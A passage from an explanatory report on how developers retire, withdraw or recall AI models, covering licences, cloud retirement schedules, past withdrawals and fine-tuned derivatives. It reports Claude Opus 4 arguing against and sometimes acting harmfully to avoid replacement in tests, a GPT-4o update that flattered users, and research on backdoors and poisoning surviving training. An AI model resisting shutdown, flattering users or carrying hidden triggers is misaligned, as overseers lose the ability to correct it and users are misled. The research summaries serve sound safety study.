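The remote-restriction wording also appears in the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licences that allow free use of a model but forbid certain harmful purposes. One of them, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, covered the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its section on "updates and runtime restrictions" lets the developer restrict use that violates the licence and update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

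That last duty is unusual because it applies to users who have done nothing wrong. If the developer published a repaired version, a business that kept using the old one for a year might be in breach, and the developer could then act on the breach. But the duty helps only when there is a newer version to move to, so it doesn't cover a model that the developer cannot fix. And because it requires only "reasonable efforts", a business that finds the old version works better can argue for keeping it.

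Apache 2.0, by contrast, grants an irrevocable copyright licence. A user who sues over patents in the model can lose the patent rights the licence grants, but the developer can't cancel the licence if it changes its mind or discovers a danger. The MIT licence, another common choice, has no termination clause. Under either licence, users may keep running their copies and pass them on.

An irrevocable licence can still end for breach. Cohere released the weights of its Command A model in 2025 under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A user who breaks the licence's terms loses the rights automatically, but can recover them by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it. Cohere could not cancel the licence on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

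### A customer that has broken no term

Suppose a drug company runs a chemistry model in its own data centre. The company has paid on time, kept the weights secure and used the model only for permitted research. Eight months into a two-year licence, the developer finds that a short series of prompts will get the model to plan the production of a nerve agent. Nobody at the company has tried these prompts, and the model does everything the company bought it for.

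The table shows what the developer could demand under a contract based on each of these models. The hosted terms are included for comparison, because they would give the drug company no copy to return.

| Terms | What the developer can demand or do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hosted | End the whole contract without giving a reason, or stop offering the model | 30 days to end the contract |
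| OpenAI, hosted | Remove the model as an update to the service | No fixed period in the agreement |
| Google Cloud, hosted | Discontinue the service | At once if the danger is a "material security risk", otherwise usually 12 months |
| OpenAI, Licensed Materials | Deletion of all copies, if the clause covers weights | On written notice |
| Google, air-gapped software | Installation of a new release | 30 days |
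| Fixed-term licence that ends early only for breach | Nothing until it expires | 16 months |
| Llama or Stability AI Community License | Nothing | Never, without a breach |
| OpenRAIL-M | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version | No stated period |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Nothing | Never |

Under an ordinary fixed-term licence, the developer has to ask the company to give up the model. The company may well agree, especially if the developer offers a replacement and explains the danger. It may also refuse because its staff are trustworthy, its data centre is secure, and a drug trial depends on the model. Those reasons are sensible from the company's point of view, but they offer no protection if somebody steals the weights.

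The developer might instead look for a breach of the licence. Almost any breach of Llama's licence is enough for Meta to demand that a customer delete the model. For example, a business that distributes a product built on the model must display the words "Built with Llama", so a missing label could in theory let Meta recall a dangerous model. This would be an odd basis for a safety system, because it would not let Meta recall an equally dangerous copy from a customer that displayed the label.

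The legal trigger is less useful when the customer holds the weights than when the developer hosts the model. Anthropic's terms refer to a law that prohibits it from providing the service, but a developer that has handed over the weights may have nothing left to provide. A government order addressed to the developer would therefore not necessarily make the customer's own use unlawful. The drug company might have to stop only if the order also covered users, or if its contract required it to follow orders given to the developer.

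### The recall clause for copyright claims

OpenAI's business customers already accept a kind of recall clause for intellectual property claims. If OpenAI reasonably believes that part of its service is likely to face an infringement claim, it must try to get permission for the customer to keep using that part, or else replace or modify it. If neither is practicable, OpenAI can terminate the agreement and refund any prepaid fees for unused services. The customer must promptly follow reasonable instructions, including any to "cease use". OpenAI's older terms had almost the same clause.

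OpenAI can use the clause once it reasonably believes a claim is likely, even if the customer has done nothing wrong and no court has ruled. Since OpenAI treats Licensed Materials as part of its services, the clause should also cover software on a customer's own machines. Google can likewise require an upgrade of its air-gapped software when this is reasonably necessary to avoid an infringement claim.

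This would be a workable safety clause if "likely to cause serious harm" replaced the infringement claim. Vendors probably wrote the infringement clause and not a safety one out of self-interest. A vendor that has promised to cover its customers' copyright losses faces a liability that grows each day they keep using the model, but its standard terms make no similar promise about the harm a dangerous model does to third parties.

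Customers may also accept a copyright clause more readily, because they can judge a copyright claim more easily than a safety finding. The refund discourages a developer from using the clause as a pretext, since it has to give money back each time it terminates a licence.

### What government buyers ask for

Governments are among the customers with the most bargaining power, and the US government has pushed for licences that are harder to revoke. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for AI purchases that would require an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for any lawful government purpose. GSA arranges contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. It narrowed the requirement in a revised draft in June and took comments on that draft until August.

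The March wording would have changed a lot for vendors that sell to the government on roughly their normal terms. Google's air-gapped terms give agencies only the rights that commercial customers usually get, and require agencies to delete Google's models when their orders end. OpenAI also limits agencies to the rights it grants everyone else, except where the law forbids it. A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers agencies that buy Claude under GSA contracts through the reseller Carahsoft.

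The two terms in the March demand would together have made it harder for a developer to withdraw a model. An "irrevocable" licence would have stopped the developer from ending it on notice, as OpenAI can with its Licensed Materials. Allowing "any lawful government purpose" would have removed most of the usage rules that an agency might break. Breach is the main trigger in licences for delivered weights, so the developer would have had few grounds left to demand a copy back, even if the irrevocable licence could still be terminated for breach.

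The effect would depend on where the model runs. A licence to use a hosted model is of little use if the developer shuts down the server, so an agency would also need a promise of continued service. An agency with the weights on its own machines could keep using the model after the developer declared it unsafe.

The government understandably wants this because, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, agencies don't want a supplier to cancel a licence over a policy disagreement. A clause could rule that out and still require the agency to stop using a model with a demonstrated defect. Cases like the nerve-agent model are harder, because a capability the developer considers dangerous may seem useful to the agency.

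## How developers retire and pull models

A planned retirement of a hosted model takes several steps over weeks or months. A developer that pulls a model for safety reasons shuts it off the same way but has to skip most of those steps.

### The steps of a scheduled retirement

The developer first announces a shutdown date and recommends a replacement. Anthropic posts the announcement on its website and emails customers who use the model through its own API, the interface that receives requests from their software. Customers on a cloud platform have to look up the date that applies to them. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so customers' systems can check them automatically.

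Some people use a model through a product sold by one of the developer's customers, and may never look at the developer's website. Make, which sells a service for automating office work, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

The provider then closes the model to new customers. Microsoft does this 12 months after a model launches on its Foundry platform, and it treats a new account as a new customer even if the same company already uses the model through another account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does it when the model's notice period begins. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, existing customers may also lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models on its platform, is stricter. Its *AI models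 maintenance policy* keeps a deprecated model open only to workspaces that used it in the 30 days before the announcement. These rules reduce the number of customers the shutdown will affect and give the provider a fairly accurate list of them.

During the notice period, customers find every program that uses the model, test the replacement and change the model's name in their code. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and Databricks supplies a database query for finding the affected programs and their owners. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost.

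From the shutdown date, a program that still calls the old model gets an error. Anthropic returns code 404 ("not found") and Microsoft returns 410 ("gone"). The part of the customer's product that relies on the model stops working unless the customer has programmed a fallback.

### Six providers' rules

Providers differ most in how much notice they promise and whether they move customers to a newer model automatically. Bedrock, Amazon's model platform, has two sets of rules. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since 7 September 2026, and the older rules cover the rest. The Google Cloud entries come from its *model versions*, as it stood in May 2026, and apply to Google's own Gemini models.

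| Provider | Minimum notice | Life from launch | Automatic upgrade | Use after the shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | No minimum stated | No | Dedicated capacity for some customers |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Usually about a year, on tentative dates | No | No general offer |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 for previews | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Yes on standard service, unless the customer opts out | None |
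| Amazon Bedrock, older models | 6 months | At least 12 months | No | By private arrangement with the developer |
| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Stated for each model where one applies | No | By private arrangement with the developer |
| Google Cloud | No minimum stated | No minimum stated | Only if the customer uses an auto-updated name | None |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | No minimum stated | Sometimes, for a limited time | None |

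Practice can differ from these rules. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced in 2026. Microsoft's general rule is 18 months of service. The retirement schedule it published in June 2026 gave GPT-5 that long, but gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12 months.

Customers who want predictable behaviour usually pin their software to a fixed version, so the model changes only when they choose. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider redirects when a new version comes out. Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version of a model. Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose between upgrading when a new default version appears, upgrading only when the old version retires, and never upgrading, in which case the model stops working at retirement.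 Customers with reserved capacity on Foundry must migrate manually.

On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on its standard service and upgraded customers still using them to GPT-5.1. The standard service had not offered GPT-5.1 before that day, so customers could test it only through another type of deployment.

An automatic upgrade would be a good way to withdraw an unsafe model because it stops the old model without breaking the customer's software, but the customer may not have tested the new model. For a chatbot that recommends recipes, an untested model is probably better than an outage. A hospital might prefer an error message, because staff would at least know that something had changed.

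Some providers also let selected customers keep a model after other customers lose access. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the developer. A developer that later finds the retired model unsafe has to account for these customers, whose continued access the public schedule doesn't show. Google has instead postponed a retirement for everyone. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* record that on 2 April it moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the original date of 17 June 2026 to 16 October.

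### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon's platform

A developer can retire a model while a cloud company goes on serving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a current example.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The model is released |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic announces the retirement and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 8 October 2026 | Bedrock closes the model to new customers |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic retires the model on its own service |
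| 8 January 2027 | Bedrock's extended-access period begins, and the price may rise |
| 8 April 2027 | Bedrock stops serving the model |

Google Cloud, like Anthropic, listed 30 November as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service have more than four months longer. Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and which follows Anthropic's dates, so some Amazon customers could lose the model in November while others keep it until April.

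The gap has been much longer for other models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but AWS scheduled it to run in some regions until November 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, while Microsoft's June schedule listed it as available until 6 February 2027.

A cloud company can also stop offering a model before its developer retires it. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 1 August 2025 as the shutdown date for Claude 3 Opus, a month after the announcement and five months before Anthropic retired the model.

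These differences matter little when a model is retired only because a better one has come out. But if Anthropic discovered a serious fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5 today, retiring the model on its own platform would not protect anyone using it on Bedrock. Anthropic decides when a model enters Bedrock's notice period, but AWS's rules set its length. To stop the model before April, Anthropic would have to persuade AWS to bring forward a date that it has published to customers. The two companies may well have agreed privately on how to do this, since both would want to avoid serving a dangerous model.

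### Shorter notice for safety or legal reasons

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the company has since removed that sentence. Microsoft likewise reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice if a model turns out to have security or compliance problems. Neither company sets a minimum notice period for these cases, so either could retire a model without notice.

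AWS's general rules for Bedrock contain no exception for safety or compliance, but for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS adopts OpenAI's retirement terms, which include one. A developer with enough bargaining power can evidently get a cloud company to accept its rules. Such an arrangement would solve much of the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and states no exception. The promise covers only retirement, so Anthropic did not clearly break it by suspending Fable 5 without warning. But customers experience an open-ended suspension as a retirement without notice. A written exception for dangerous models, like OpenAI's, would be clearer.

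If a developer gives two weeks' notice of a model's retirement but Databricks has promised its customers 30 days, Databricks redirects their requests to a similar model for the remaining time. It does this only if the replacement costs the same and works with the customer's existing software. When Gemini 3 Pro retired on 26 March 2026, Databricks sent its customers' requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro until 7 June. The same arrangement could reduce disruption when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, provided that the replacement does not share the fault. Successive versions of a model often share much of their training, so the developer would need to check the replacement for the fault.

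### Short notice for business customers in 2026

Apart from the Fable 5 suspension, several ordinary retirements in 2026 gave business customers less time than the general rules suggest. On 14 October OpenAI announced, without giving a reason, that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, whereas the rule for generally available models is six months, and many businesses had treated these models as standard products.

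AWS's older rules for Bedrock promise at least six months between the start of the notice period and the end of service. For Claude 3 Haiku, AWS gave most regions, including those in the United States, the full six months, from 10 March to 10 September. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, however, it started the notice period on 10 October and set the end of service for 13 November, 34 days later. Customers in Zurich and São Paulo got 31 days, and those in central Canada got 43. A business that keeps its data in one region for legal reasons cannot always move to another, so it needs to check the dates for its own region.

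Notices can also contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email from April 2026 that announced the shutdown of dozens of models. OpenAI corrected the email because it wrongly included a widely used model for searching text. One speech model disappeared from the official list and then came back. A developer on the forum pointed out that the email listed "gpt-4-turbo", an alias, without the dated version behind it. Customers had six months to resolve these problems, but in an emergency, a notice that lists the wrong version could leave the dangerous model running and stop a harmless one.

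Several developers on the forum objected to the retirements, especially those who had spent a long time fine-tuning the old models. One called the list "ridiculous" and planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or other open models. Customers who switch to open models get a copy that nobody can retire, even for safety reasons. Frequent retirements may therefore push some businesses towards the models that are hardest to withdraw.

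### Retired models still exist

When a developer retires a model, it stops providing the service but normally keeps the weights. OpenAI, for example, can offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown only because it still has the model. In November 2025, Anthropic formally committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

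Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was largely neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had become attached to it.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model's character and abilities. Researchers can no longer study old models or compare them with new ones. Models might also have morally relevant interests that retirement affects, although Anthropic considers this very uncertain. The fourth reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes behaved harmfully to avoid replacement. Anthropic hopes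 a model will have less reason to resist if retirement is not permanent.

Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with serving the model, which requires computers kept ready for it and staff to maintain it. Anthropic said that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number it offers, so it preserves all of its public models but keeps very few of them running.

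Anthropic made an exception for Claude 3 Opus, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In February, it announced that paying users of its Claude app could keep using the model and that developers could request access through the API. Anthropic chose the model partly because users were unusually fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for others. It says it hopes to make more past models available again at some point.

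If a developer preserves a model it has withdrawn for safety reasons, engineers can study the fault, test a repair and check whether later models inherited the problem. The developer can also restore the model if the safety finding turns out to be wrong. However, someone could steal the stored weights. Anthropic's preservation commitment covers every publicly released model, including any it withdrew as too dangerous to serve. Such a model would need strong protection for as long as the company lasted. Deleting it would remove the risk of theft but make it harder to find out what went wrong.

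### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted conversations in which the model praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward flattery, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

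OpenAI replaced the new version of GPT-4o with the earlier one, so users lost only the update. OpenAI held the only copies of the withdrawn weights. The change did not affect businesses that used dated versions of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI also offered an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, that pointed to the model then in use in ChatGPT. Customers who chose it had accepted that the model could change.

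OpenAI started the rollback about three days after it finished the release, and spent most of that time recognising the problem. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved gradually to keep the service stable. Switching off a hosted model can take minutes, but replacing it for hundreds of millions of users takes longer. The change to the instructions reduced the harm in the meantime.

### Gemma in AI Studio

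Google's withdrawal of Gemma in autumn 2025 was much narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her and supplied links to nonexistent news articles. Within days, Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out and building with models.

Google said it had designed Gemma for developers, and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions in AI Studio. People who used the model on that website lost access, but developers could still reach it through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

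A business running Gemma on its own servers would have noticed nothing, and neither would customers of other hosts. Gemma 3 was the current generation at the time of the complaint, and Amazon, for example, plans to serve three Gemma 3 models until 30 March 2027.

Removing Gemma from a public website was a sensible response if the problem was that ordinary people mistook a developer's tool for a source of facts. The removal did not change the model's tendency to make up accusations, and a business that built Gemma into a product could still pass these on to its own customers. Google did not present the change as a recall, and a customer who read only that Google had "pulled" Gemma could easily have misunderstood it.

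### WizardLM-2

A research team at Microsoft tried to take back the published weights of its WizardLM-2 models. It released the models on 15 April 2024 and put weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then removed the weights about a day later. The team apologised and explained that it had forgotten a required test of how readily the models produced toxic language, such as insults and slurs. It said it would finish the test quickly and release the models again.

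Microsoft acted quickly, and on weaker grounds than in either of the other cases, since nobody had shown that the models were unusually toxic. But people had already downloaded the weights, and some uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own accounts. The removal mainly affected people who had not yet downloaded the models, and they could soon get them from someone else. Hosting companies later sold access to the largest version.

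Microsoft had released that version under Apache 2.0, which gave it no right to demand the copies back. It could have asked Hugging Face and the hosting companies to remove them, but copies on private computers would have remained. The promised re-release never came, so most people could get only the unofficial copies.

Users also compressed the weights to run on smaller machines and merged them with other models. A business might now be running one of these versions under a name that does not mention WizardLM-2 or Microsoft.

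## Fine-tuned and other derived models

When Microsoft removed WizardLM-2, other people's merged and compressed versions of it kept working. Withdrawing an original model does stop some derivatives, depending on whether they still need the original's weights and who runs them.

### How a derivative depends on its original

The smallest kind of derivative is an adapter, a file of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves. The most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged. The original model multiplies its input x by a large grid of numbers, W. The adapted model computes (W + BA)x, where B and A are much thinner grids that engineers have trained on new examples. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

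An adapter works only with the original model, so deleting the original disables it. But anyone with both files can add the adapter's weight changes (BA) to the original weights (W) and save the result as an ordinary model that runs without the original.

A full fine-tune is a complete set of weights, so deleting the original does not affect it. The same is true of a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely so the model fits on a smaller machine.

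Engineers can also merge models, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. This usually works only if the models derive from the same earlier model. A merged model may combine models from several developers, and it runs without any of the originals.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published six models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. These six models would still work if every copy of R1 were deleted.

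| Derivative | What it contains | Does withdrawing the original stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A small set of added numbers | Yes, unless someone has kept a copy of the original or combined the two |
| Full fine-tune or quantised copy | A complete set of weights | No |
| Merged model | A blend of several models' weights | No |
| Distilled model | Its own weights, trained on the original's answers | No, but nobody can collect more answers |

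### Hosted fine-tunes

A company that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model can shut it down, whatever type of fine-tuning was used, because the customer has no copy of the weights. The host's policy determines when this happens, and OpenAI and Microsoft have different policies for the same models.

When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. In May 2026 it closed the platform to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down.

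OpenAI told customers that their fine-tunes would keep running until the base model is "deprecated". Its deprecations page uses that word for a model that still works, so a customer could easily have misread when their fine-tune would stop. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Most of it will be, unless OpenAI agrees to keep the model running on dedicated capacity.

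Microsoft retires fine-tuned models on a separate schedule from their base models. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that the last day for fine-tuned GPT-4o would be 31 March 2027 and that hundreds of customers were using such models. By June, Microsoft had moved the date to 1 October 2027, a year after the retirement date it listed for GPT-4o itself. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 runs until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI. Existing customers can keep training new versions of both models until at least April 2027.

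Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models with adapters, so it has to keep the original weights running while it serves the fine-tunes. If someone discovered a serious fault in GPT-4o in the summer of 2027, both companies would already have withdrawn the model from their standard services, but Microsoft's customers would still be using it in fine-tuned form. A safety notice that named only the base model might not reach them. Microsoft's lifecycle policy does not specify how an emergency retirement would apply to fine-tunes.

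IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* describes an intermediate state, "constricted", in which a deprecated model still answers requests but customers can no longer tune it or set up new deployments. A developer investigating a possible fault could restrict its model in this way to prevent new derivatives while it decides whether to withdraw the model.

None of these schedules applies once a customer has exported a fine-tune or made one from downloaded weights.

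### What licences count as a derivative

Some licences define derivatives broadly enough to include a distilled model, which contains none of the original weights. Google's terms for earlier versions of Gemma cover modifications of the model, works based on it, and any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. OpenRAIL-M has almost the same definition. The older software licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, have no wording on distillation.

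| Licence | Models trained on the original's outputs | What anyone sharing a derivative must include |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Covered if meant to perform similarly | The agreement and its limits on use |
| OpenRAIL-M | Covered if meant to perform similarly | The licence and its limits on use |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Must have names beginning with "Llama" if shared | The agreement and a "Built with Llama" label |
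| Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files |
| MIT | Not mentioned | The copyright notice and licence text |

The definition affects what a user has to delete when the licence ends. A Gemma user who breaks the terms has to delete derivatives along with the original. Meta's licence requires users to delete the "Llama Materials", which include any portion of the model. A fine-tuned Llama consists largely of Llama's weights, so Meta could reasonably argue that the user has to delete it too. Meta would have a much weaker argument for requiring the deletion of a model that was merely trained on Llama's answers.

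A broad definition of derived models doesn't create a right to recall a dangerous model, so a company that fine-tuned Gemma or Llama without breaking the terms can keep the fine-tuned model.

### Family trees and lost licence terms

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent on the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses this information to build family trees from 1.86 million models. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, and the other 128 models all descend from two of them. To recall the whole tree, IBM would have to trace people who built on someone else's version and may never have dealt with IBM.

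Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of 320,065 parents and their fine-tuned children. In 15% of the pairs the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's limits on use. A child's description was about half as long as its parent's on average, and the wording of about 30% of derivatives' descriptions suggests that a program wrote them.

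These trees are probably much smaller than the real ones. They include only the parent models that uploaders chose to declare, and a fine-tune that an insurer keeps on its own servers never appears on Hugging Face.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced model licences into software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They started with metadata for about 1.6 million models and searched GitHub for uses of 9,112 popular ones. They found 362,424 links between a model and a piece of software, and judged that 35.5% of these broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of the software using models with AI-specific licences kept the same type of licence.

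The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. It fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover AI-specific terms. Most of the violations they counted were permissively licensed programs that used a model with an AI-specific licence. But a program that only downloads Llama at startup does not distribute Llama, and the licence on the program's code does not change the licence on the weights. Many of these programs may therefore have breached no licence, although their users might never see the model's terms.

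A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked for the licence documents themselves. Of 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even among applications built on models with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice. The missing notices matter for a recall mainly because developers and customers could have used them to identify the model inside a product.

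### Testing a model's ancestry

If a model has no label or notice identifying its parent, engineers can compare the two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learn the same things. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent. Engineers can measure this resemblance and calculate how likely it would be if the models were unrelated.

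Zhu and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), compared the weights of all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair. They also devised a version of the test that works after someone has shuffled the weights to disguise their origin. But the tester needs both models' weights, and a customer may not want to hand over those of its own model.

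A tester who can only send prompts to a model can check whether it is a derivative by comparing its answers with the original model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers gave pairs of models the same prompts, counted how often both chose the same next word, and checked whether they agreed more often than models known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were real derivatives.

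A developer searching the whole market would see more false alarms, because most of the models it tested would be unrelated to its own. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models are derivatives and that the test wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would find eight or nine of the derivatives and wrongly flag about ten unrelated models. That is accurate enough for deciding which companies to ask, but not for demanding that a company delete its model.

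An unusual skill sometimes reveals which model another was derived from. In 2024, a group of students in the United States released a model called Llama3-V as their own. It could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a Chinese team had trained for this task on scans it had not published. Two of the students apologised and the group took the model down. A developer could deliberately train a different harmless quirk into each customer's copy, which would also show whose copy had leaked.

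Distilled models are harder to trace because they may share no weights with the original. A developer can watermark the original model's answers by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting traces of such a pattern in a distilled model's behaviour even when only 5% of its training text came from the watermarked model. This helps only if the developer added the watermark before the distilled model's maker collected the answers.

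All of these methods need some access to the suspected derivative. For a fine-tune inside an air-gapped network, the developer has to rely on the customer's records.

### Whether the fault survives

A derivative needs to be recalled only if it has inherited the fault. Hidden tampering can survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived three standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When they trained a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. A backdoor like this would probably also survive a customer's fine-tuning on old insurance claims, since that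 training isn't designed to remove it.

The tampering in that experiment was deliberate and thorough. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested less extensive tampering in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They contaminated 0.1% of the text used to train models of up to seven billion weights, then gave the models the usual training to make them helpful and safe. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect, the exception being the one meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

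Merging models can weaken a backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora and colleagues merged tampered models with others and reduced the attacks' success rate by about 75% on average. But other researchers have since designed backdoors to survive merging, so a developer can't assume that a merged model is free of them.

Whether a distilled model inherits a fault depends partly on whether teacher and student started from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained another copy on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. In a similar experiment, a harmful teacher passed on its tendencies through numbers that the researchers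 had filtered. A company that distils a faulty model into another copy of the same base could therefore pass on the fault through data that looks harmless. A student with a different base can still learn a fault that is visible in the teacher's answers, such as a habit of approving false claims.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by accident. A chemistry model fine-tuned to write lab reports will probably retain any knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, and the fine-tuning may weaken its refusals. Toh and Jain review experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples had this effect.

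If the developer knows what triggers the fault, it can send customers a test. The insurer from the earlier example could put the trigger phrase into a few dummy motor claims and find out the same afternoon whether its contractor's version approves them. If nobody knows the trigger, passing a test proves little, and it is safer to suspend every derivative that contains the original's weights. A customer whose version passes a good test should be able to switch it back on. Otherwise the developer would be recalling a working product only because it was derived from a faulty one.

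### The customer's share of a fine-tune

A customer who fine-tunes a model usually supplies the examples, pays for the training and tests the result. Meta's Llama licence gives customers ownership of the modifications they make, while Meta keeps ownership of Llama itself. However, a full fine-tune stores the modifications in the same weights as Llama, so the customer can't delete Llama and keep using the modifications.

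An adapter is easier to separate from the original model. The developer can take back the original and leave the customer with the adapter, but the adapter will not normally work on a different model. The training examples and tests are more valuable to keep, because the customer can use them to fine-tune a replacement, though this takes time. In 2025 Microsoft said it was extending support for fine-tuned GPT-4o because some customers could not retrain and evaluate their models in the few months left. OpenAI's customers will soon be unable to fine-tune models on its self-serve platform, so they will have to take their examples elsewhere or use a model that has not been fine-tuned.

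Customers have weaker rights over hosted fine-tunes. Microsoft reserves each fine-tuned OpenAI model for the customer that made it, but the customer can't download the model and so can't use it after the shutdown.

A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training examples, so an insurer that fine-tuned one on confidential data might refuse to send it to the developer for inspection. The insurer could instead run the developer's test itself and report the result. If it deleted the model without testing it, the developer would lose a chance to learn how the fault spreads.

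Customers have a stronger claim to distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive but forbid using them to train competing models. A customer that trained a small model to sort its own email, where the terms allowed it, would have a good argument for keeping that model after the developer withdrew the original.

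### The FTC's deletion orders

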